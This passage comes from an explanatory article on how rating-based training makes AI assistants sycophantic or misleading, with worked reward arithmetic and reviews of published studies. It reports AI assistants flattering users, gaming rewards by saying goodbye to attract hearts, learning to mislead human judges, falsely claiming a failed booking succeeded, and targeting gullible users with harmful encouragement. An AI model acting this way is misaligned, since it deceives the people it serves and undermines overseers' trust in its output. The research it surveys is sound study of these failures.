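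Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula to train an assistant directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. The ideal solution is the same as with a reward model, so bias in people's choices still affects the assistant. Another method, called best-of-N, generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### An agreeable wrong answer

Suppose people choose an agreeable reply over a blunt one 60% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. The reward difference that predicts this is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. Suppose they choose a correct reply over an otherwise equal wrong one 55% of the time, which gives 0.201. If the two effects add, and the assistant starts out equally likely to give each kind of reply, training with β = 0.1 has these results:

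| Reply | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable and correct | 0.606 | 25% | 86.6% |
| Agreeable and wrong | 0.405 | 25% | 11.6% |
| Blunt and correct | 0.201 | 25% | 1.5% |
| Blunt and wrong | 0 | 25% | 0.2% |

The share of correct replies rises from 50% to 88%. When a reply can be both agreeable and correct, training on these ratings makes the assistant more accurate, even though people care more about agreement than correctness.

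The trouble comes when the user believes something false and the only agreeable reply is one that endorses it. That leaves a choice between an agreeable wrong reply and a blunt correct one. The wrong reply has the higher reward, by 0.205, and the model predicts that people will prefer it 55% of the time. Training multiplies its odds relative to the correct reply by e^(0.205 / 0.1), or nearly eight:

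| Chance of the agreeable wrong reply before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 89% |

If the assistant starts out giving two replies equally often, a slight preference of 55 to 45 thus leads it to give the preferred one 89% of the time. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more frequent until the penalty for changing outweighs the extra reward, rather than matching the proportion of people who prefer each reply. Going from 89% to 100% would add 0.023 to the average reward but 0.036 to the penalty.

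The same bias has a much larger effect when β is small. It multiplies the odds by 1.2 when β is 1, by 1.5 when β is 0.5, and by 60 when β is 0.05.

### What can outweigh the bias

The 60% and 55% are made up. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from real human comparisons that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and the study estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of those choices. But truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

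If agreement won 56% of comparisons in the example instead of 60%, training would multiply the odds of the agreeable wrong reply by 1.5 instead of nearly eight. If truthfulness mattered slightly more to people than agreement, training would reduce those odds.

Better raters could reverse the result, because strong training also amplifies a preference for accuracy. If experts liked agreeable replies as much as everyone else does, but chose a correct reply over an otherwise equal wrong one 75% of the time, they would choose the blunt correct reply over the agreeable wrong one two times in three. Training would then multiply the odds of the blunt correct reply relative to the agreeable wrong one by about 1,000.

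A developer can also add a reward from another source. If a fact-checking system added 0.3 to the reward of every correct reply, training would cut the odds of the agreeable wrong reply to about two-fifths of their starting value. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from increasing how often the assistant endorses false claims. In this example the penalty is 0.205, exactly the gap in reward. The penalty is harder to apply than to calculate, because the system has to detect both that the user's claim is false and that the reply endorses it. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

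Shapira and colleagues also measured the bias in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. Selecting replies by reward made an assistant agree more often on those questions, but less often on questions where corrections scored higher. So training on a reward model doesn't always make an assistant more sycophantic, even when the reward model has some bias.

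But a developer can't rely on average scores alone. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the tenth is charming and gets 1. Agreeing replies average 0.1, so weak training, with β = 1, makes the assistant slightly less likely to agree. Stronger training, with β = 0.1, makes the charming replies so much more likely that the odds of agreement rise about 300-fold.

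### Heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues traced the process from users' clicks to a changed assistant. They trained a reward model on a million replies from Meta's chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart, to predict which replies would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

They then trained three versions of a new assistant. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from reward models trained on expert raters' comparisons, but different weights on predicted hearts. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

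| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase in hearts was from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Han and colleagues say the trained assistants maintained helpfulness and safety. That fairly describes the version with the smaller weight, but it is hard to reconcile with another version's 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

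Users often gave a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model picked up this pattern, and the assistant learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version with the largest weight on hearts said goodbye after every message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

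The 0.95 correlation did not reveal this problem, because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained to get hearts. It also measured how well the reward model predicted hearts, not how well it recognised good answers. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised an assistant for rightly refusing a request.

### What companies disclose about user feedback

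Large companies still train on user feedback, but as one signal among several. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. It lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' opinions and agreement with OpenAI's written principles among the factors in the company's rewards. The withdrawn update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the written principles come first, and these ratings help teach the model how to apply them.

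User feedback also affects which models a company releases. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they use it. A company that picks the best-liked of several candidates is applying best-of-N selection to whole models instead of single replies. An assistant could therefore become more agreeable over a series of updates even if nobody used ratings as a training reward.

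More recent documents confirm that companies use such data but give few details:

- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, allows for training on chats when a user sends feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise gives permission. It also lists preference data used in reinforcement learning.
- **Google:** Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists users' chats and human-preference data. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds reinforcement learning with problem-solving and theorem-proving data.
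- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users, human trainers and researchers, along with synthetic data.

None of these documents gives the weight of user ratings relative to other rewards, and neither Anthropic nor Google explains whether its preference data comes from users, paid raters or both. This vagueness is common. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, assessed 80 of the training summaries that European law requires and found many vague or incomplete.

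The users who supply the data aren't representative of all users. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business customers by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Feedback from people using ChatGPT at home may therefore influence training more than feedback from a law firm or a hospital.

The other rewards limit the bias in some areas more than others. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof no matter how pleasant it is to read, so flattery can't raise that part of the reward. No such check exists for advice about a marriage or a business plan. For those conversations, a second AI model can score replies against written principles, such as a rule against flattery. But if developers trained the second model on human preferences too, it may miss some of the same flattery.

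### Learning from conversations and from individual users

Only a few users give ratings, but many write another message, which often reveals more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would. For example, a student who replies "I follow the steps but not why we divide" has told the tutor what the explanation was missing.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, used replies of this kind to train an AI tutor. Another language model played the student, with a hidden preference for either direct explanation or guiding questions. After each exchange, a frozen copy of the original tutor model received the student's reaction and a description of the preferred style. At each point in the tutor's answer, it estimated which word should have come next. Training then moved the tutor's word choices towards those estimates, skipping answers that needed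 no correction.

This gives the tutor much more information than one score for a whole reply. But a reaction reflects only what the student noticed. A student who has accepted a wrong explanation is more likely to thank the tutor than to ask for a correction.

Shen and colleagues also used the conversation to work out which style each student preferred. Other developers personalise an assistant by looking up a user's earlier conversations or by learning from differences between users' ratings. The argument for personalisation is that an average may not describe any individual user. In the worked example, agreeable replies won 60% of comparisons, which could mean that half of users choose them 75% of the time and the other half only 45%. With a separate reward for each group, the same training would divide the odds of an agreeable wrong reply by about 55 for users who dislike agreement and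 multiply them by nearly 8,000 for those who like it. Personalisation would protect the first group from the second group's preferences, but it would make the assistant far less reliable for the second group.

A preferred style of teaching can cause the same problem. Shen and colleagues tested their tutor on simulated students and found that it suited the students' preferences better than tutors with a fixed style did, as judged by another AI model. They didn't test whether the students learned more. The Harvard physics students felt they had learned more from the lecture, so a tutor that adapted to their preferences might well have given them more lectures.

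## Evidence on assistants trained on ratings

Researchers could check the Harvard physics students' ratings against a test. For AI assistants, they compare ratings with an answer key, a larger model's evaluation, or what people think and intend to do after taking advice.

Suppose a café owner asks an assistant for a business plan and gives the result a thumbs-up. That rating could be misleading for three reasons. The owner may miss an error, such as a wrong sum in a spreadsheet cell that nobody opens. The owner may like an error, for example if the assistant calls a weak plan excellent. Or the plan may be good, but the owner may be worse off later for never having learned to write one. A rater with more time might catch the wrong sum, and a rater with no stake in the café might resist the flattery, but neither could rate a harm that hasn't happened yet.

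### When the reward model misjudges its raters

Even if the raters are always right, the assistant may also learn to produce replies that score well with the reward model but that people would have rejected.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every reply would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with this model and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model against the newly trained reward models and scored its replies with both those models and the original one.

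The judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the learned reward model kept rising. For best-of-N selection, the judge's score followed a simple formula:

judge's score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. The number α describes how much early optimisation helps, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes catch up. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the results would be:

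| Replies generated per question | Distance d | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Random noise in the reward model wouldn't normally produce such a fall. Suppose the model's score is the judge's score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing high-scoring replies then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the judge's score rises half as much as the reward model's but never falls. A fall suggests that the reward model is systematically wrong about the unusual replies that strong optimisation finds.

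Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping the training early, and did not improve quality at the same distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

This experiment shows only that a reward model's scores can diverge from the judgments of its own raters. It doesn't demonstrate any of the three failures in the café example, because it defines true quality as the judge's verdict, and flattery would have counted as quality if the judge had liked it.

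*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern even in methods that train an assistant without a separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

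Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much more data helps. A judge model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and they recorded the best score that each smaller reward model could achieve before further optimisation stopped helping. This score rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, as in the simplest form of their theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only 41%.

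The reason is similar to why the highest of several random draws rises with the number of draws. For a bell curve, the highest of 10 draws is on average about 1.5 SD above the mean, the highest of 100 about 2.5 SD, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2 SD, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when random noise changed a third of the judge's labels, though Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human raters. A company with millions of thumbs-up ratings can therefore expect its reward model to represent its users better, though with diminishing returns. More ratings from the same users won't remove a bias that those users share.

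### Errors that raters cannot see

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether training a model on approval makes people worse at judging its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two sets: two-choice questions about long stories, and programming problems with a full set of automatic tests. They trained models on each set. For 250 questions from each, they had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

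The judges were well qualified. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. The judges were also paid more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to reject wrong answers that were pleasant to read.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways. One used a reward model built from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies. The other used a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar story questions. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

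| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers judged right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier.

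The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. The story model invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, whereas the original model's inventions had sometimes been nonsense. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge had thought of but only 27% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed at least one of the judge's tests. These results clearly show raters missing errors, but it is much less clear how often ordinary training would produce such models.

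#### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code for these experiments and describe serious flaws. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, without the story, so it could reward answers only for being convincing, not for being correct. After training, the language model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time and made up an argument for it.

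Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with complete stories for both models, a newer base model and some smaller changes. They used a reward model trained on general preferences, as in the first row of the table. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The 72% is also some of the best evidence for training on preferences. The reward model had learned which replies people like rather than which answers are correct, yet optimising for its score raised accuracy, measured against an independent answer key, by 23 percentage points. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model has enough information to recognise it, giving that answer can be the easiest way to be convincing.

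The original paper's first author told the reviewers that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The reviewers replied that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. Part of the original result still stands, because the paper's own human judges did have the stories and approved more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues also repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't test people. In the programming experiment, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and nobody yet knows how much of the effect would remain with the full descriptions.

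A developer could easily create the same conditions by accident. Someone who rates an assistant's summary of a contract without reading the contract is in the same position as the reward model that never saw the story.

#### Persuasive answers to common misconceptions

Raters can also miss errors when nothing has been hidden from them. In their 2023 study, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and prepared replies to a user who believed each one. One reply agreed persuasively, and another corrected the user and explained why. For each misconception, five crowd-workers who couldn't look anything up chose between the two. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but did so less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

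These workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so they had less reason to want agreement. Their mistakes are better evidence that people can't always recognise falsehoods than that people enjoy hearing them.

The reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the falsehood higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. A company could reduce the second problem by training its assistant to explain corrections, without changing what raters reward.

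The researchers also had a model told to be sycophantic write 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the reward model to choose the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

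### Errors that raters like

Agreement is often pleasant, and people may reward it even when they have all the information they need. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in 2023, and all of them changed their answers to suit the user. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in Meta's Llama 2.

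The assistants were all trained on human feedback, but that doesn't prove the feedback made them sycophantic. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from a different model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

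The reward model also chose less sycophantic replies, without retraining, when the researchers began each conversation with a request for truthful answers. So it had learned something about which replies were truthful, but by default it gave this too little weight.

#### Advice about personal conflicts

All of these tests had correct answers, but many people ask assistants questions that have no answer key, such as whether they were right to leave a party early or lie to a sister. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how an assistant's agreement affects people in such cases.

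The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had condemned the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51%. Some of that may be error or honest disagreement, because the researchers chose only condemned posts, which fixed the human rate at 0%. They report that the result also held when they compared the models with judgements from other online workers.

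Three experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a condemned post and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated the reply or the chatbot, how right they thought they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or repair the situation.

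| Effect of sycophantic advice, on seven-point scales | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophantic advice got higher ratings than critical advice, but it left people more self-righteous and less willing to make peace. When they wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict, 75% of those who had read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic advice.

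In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person. These participants rated it more highly than those who were told the same reply came from an AI, but their views of the conflict didn't change any more. Distrusting an AI adviser doesn't necessarily protect participants from its influence.

Even this small difference in quality ratings may be enough to affect training. The published interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for ratings in the real-conflict experiment. With that spread, a sycophantic conversation would get a higher rating than a critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference for agreement that made training favour agreeable wrong answers in the earlier Bradley–Terry example.

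This calculation compares flattery with criticism, though, not with good advice. In the real-conflict experiment, one chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title). Critical advice could have made people feel guilty about things that weren't their fault. Without a neutral chatbot, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval.

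It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts, because the researchers heard only one side. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement, because the forum's verdict provides an outside standard. The researchers took all the measures in one session, so nobody knows whether the participants actually apologised less, or still felt as certain a week later.

With those limits, Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that raters like the error. Some participants may also have missed it, since they described the two chatbots as objective about equally often.

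#### Users who dislike flattery

Some users dislike being agreed with. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for discussions of flattery and agreement posted in the second half of 2025, and found 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Many posters found the praise irritating and had worked out ways to test for it. One startup founder deliberately proposed bad business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported them. Others gave the same question to two assistants and compared the answers.

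Other users wanted affirmation, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma, and some found it helpful. The study didn't measure whether they were better off. Its search terms also favoured users who had noticed the flattery, and those who hadn't would have had no reason to post about it. Still, the posts are a reason not to treat every warm reply as an error or every complaint about tone as evidence of harm.

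### Ratings from simulated users

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues trained an assistant on thumbs-up from the people it was advising. Doing that with harmful advice would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to be safe, collected simulated ratings of its replies, trained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones, and repeated the process.

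They designed four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating, and these happen to cover all three failures:

| Situation | What the assistant learned to do | Why the simulated user approved |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Claim that the booking had succeeded | The user couldn't see the error message |
| Talking about a harmful urge | Encourage the user to give in | The user wanted encouragement |
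| Discussing politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | The user wanted agreement |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks | The experience was pleasant at first |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking assistant also learned a subtler tactic. After the tool failed, it sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, instead of mentioning the failure.

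In the conversations about harmful urges, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users sensible people who rated bad advice poorly. The background text described the rest as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this second group was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from the text and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Someone who looked only at the average rating, or spot-checked a few dozen conversations, could easily miss this.

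Attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training barely reduced it but improved scores on safety tests, which could make a developer too confident. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the assistant learned subtler manipulation instead.

The simulation shows what training can do with ratings of this kind, but not how many real people would give them, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' instructions. They concede that the last situation in the table is unrealistic, since the simulated user always enjoyed the harmful choice. It is also the only example of delayed harm, so the evidence for that failure is weaker here than for the other two.

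Evidence from real users has since confirmed the general mechanism, though the effects were milder. When Meta trained a chatbot to attract heart reactions, as described earlier, it began saying goodbye too often. Williams and colleagues had found deception that looked deliberate, but their simulated users rewarded deception directly, and the assistant had no competing reward for honesty.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

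The best-documented failure in a widely used assistant came a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

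#### What changed in the training

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately, but according to the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

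A small addition can have that effect. Suppose a balanced reply scores 0.2 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.6 lower on user ratings. Training on the main reward alone favours the balanced reply. If the developer gives the main reward 70% of the weight and the ratings 30%, the balanced reply's advantage becomes 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04, so training favours the flattering one. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

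OpenAI calls user ratings one likely contributor to the sycophancy and reports that memory also made it worse in some cases. Nobody outside the company can tell how the update would have behaved without the new reward.

#### What the tests missed

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release checked for sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its written principles discouraged it.

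Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead, which it later described as the wrong call. In StudentBench, experts had clear preferences among tutors whose students learned about equally well, but with GPT-4o, the testers' vague unease was a better guide than the users' approval.

OpenAI also monitored user feedback after the full release, and within two days it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so users weren't simply wrong. People may like an agreeable reply the first time but tire of the same praise after fifty messages. After a public release, many users can also discuss what they see, while participants in a small trial each see only their own conversations.

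The episode fits two of the three failures. The trial users apparently liked the sycophantic version, and OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But the company hasn't published ratings alongside any measure of what happened to users, so the episode is weaker evidence about harm than the experiments on personal conflicts. It does more to show that a large company can release a model that pleases people too much, even with several other rewards and a full set of tests.

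#### What OpenAI altered

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, try some new versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

The company also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A rating given a month later could reflect the café owner's regret about an overpraised plan, but not the wrong sum in the spreadsheet if the owner never finds it.

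## Training and judging on later outcomes

OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but evidence of lasting benefit takes weeks or months to arrive and is much noisier than a thumbs-up, which users give within seconds.

### The cost of waiting for an exam

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new sequencing policy raises exam scores by 0.15 SD, the gain in the Taipei trial. Half the students get the new policy and half keep the old one. The usual formula for the size of each group is

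students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the policies are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. For 0.15 SD, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 700 students per group. Because the effect size is squared, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many students.

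The Taipei analysis had 770 students. Chung and colleagues report a standard error of 0.067 SD, so a trial like theirs would detect a true effect of 0.15 SD only about 60% of the time. An estimate had to exceed 0.13 SD to be statistically significant, so if the true effect was 0.10 SD, the trial could have detected it only with an estimate that was too high.

Detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two replies takes a similar number of judgements, about 780 at the same error rates. But the developer of a popular assistant can collect those in a day, while a developer who waits for a five-month course to end gets only two rounds of improvement a year.

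Exam results are also hard to trace back to particular decisions. Students in Taipei typically had to do 15 problems in each of ten modules, so the algorithm made about 150 choices for each student before there was an exam score. If those choices contributed equally to the gain, each added 0.001 SD. Measuring the effect of one choice would require nearly 16 million students per group.

Software can avoid this difficulty when it can replay the same situation, which is impossible with a child learning algebra. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant that learns to ask simulated users what they want. The training program runs 32 conversations from the same starting point and subtracts their average score from each conversation's score, so the assistant learns from what it did differently.

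A developer can also reward each small step, but steps that score well individually may produce a poor result overall. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026), agents running simulated businesses were trained on how well they restocked single items. Their daily scores rose, but they made less profit over 90 days. Orders carried minimum fees, stock aged, and every purchase drew on the same cash, so a decision that looked good one day could cause trouble later.

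### Exams as a check and as a reward

The "performance" that the Taipei algorithm was built to maximise was a score for choosing the right difficulty, not the exam result. It estimated how many serious attempts the student would now need, then used hand-picked thresholds to decide which of the four difficulty levels was ideal. Choosing that level earned 1 point, and a quarter of a point was deducted for each level it was off.

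An algorithm could maximize that reward while teaching very little. Its model assumed that every problem brought the student closer to mastery, and that harder problems did so faster. A student who learned nothing from hard problems would therefore have looked like a slow learner, and the result wouldn't have counted against hard problems. The paper exam was valuable because it didn't depend on any of those assumptions.

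A test can lose this independence even if the tutor never trains on it. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, each with 385 students, and keeps the one with the best exam results. The winner will typically score about 0.1 SD above the average by luck alone, which is nearly two-thirds of the Taipei gain, so the developer needs to test it again with new students. The business-agent project followed this principle by using one set of simulated businesses for training, another for choosing between versions, and a third that the researchers ran only once, at the end.

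Using a delayed, unassisted exam as the reward would bring training closer to what a school wants. The tutor would get no credit for answers it had supplied, or for knowledge students had forgotten by the exam. But it might learn to teach whatever that exam covers, much as teachers did in the districts where Koretz's audit tests exposed inflated scores. New questions each term would help, as would a second exam that never affects training.

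Some developers use a predicted outcome as the reward instead. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on chatbot tutors, describes one project that rewarded a tutor partly for a model's estimate of the chance that the student's next answer would be right.

### Simulated students as the reward

A simulated student can also answer the tutor. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built simulated students for chess, English writing and mathematics, and used the chess version to train a tutor.

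They wanted each simulated player to make the same mistakes as a real one and to respond to teaching. They trained a small language model on 100,000 records from 100 players on Lichess, a free chess site, then adapted copies of it to 30 other players, using 1,000 records for each. The copies predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it played the student. After reading a tutor's guidance, the copies switched to the best move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4.

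To train the tutor, Yang and colleagues started each exercise from a real player's mistake. The tutor wrote some guidance, a simulated student chose a new move, and the chess engine Stockfish had already worked out how good each move was. The basic reward was

reward = tanh(improvement / 500)

The improvement is measured in hundredths of a pawn and capped at 1,500, and the tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1. A new move three pawns better than the old one earns a reward of 0.54.

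One tutor trained with the general StudentSim model, before its adaptation to individual players. Another trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and a third had no reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players then compared the tutors' explanations of 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written which. They completed 74 sets of ratings:

| Tutor | No seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
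|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on all three measures, but a more realistic simulated student may not be the reason. Its reward had two parts that the GPT-5.4 version lacked. One favoured Socratic teaching, which works through questions, and the other penalised explanations that misdescribed the board. The raters judged personalisation for a student who liked Socratic teaching, so two of the three measures closely matched these parts. The gap in the quality of guidance, which neither part targeted so directly, was only 0.23 points. Training a tutor with StudentSim but without these parts would have shown how much the simulator contributed.

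The ratings also don't show that anyone's chess improved, because the study didn't test any learners.

#### A student who is too easy to teach

Yang and colleagues measured responsiveness by how often the simulated student found the best move after guidance. A simulated student who found it after every hint would get a perfect score, though no real student is that easy to teach. Language models wrote the chess guidance in the training data, so there was no record of how real players reacted to it.

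The basic reward also favours giving the answer away. The StudentSim players found the correct move 99.6% of the time when the guidance explained the mistake and named the move, compared with 76.5% after Socratic questions. A tutor rewarded only for the student's next move would learn to name it, and might then help students no more than the unrestricted chatbot did in Turkey.

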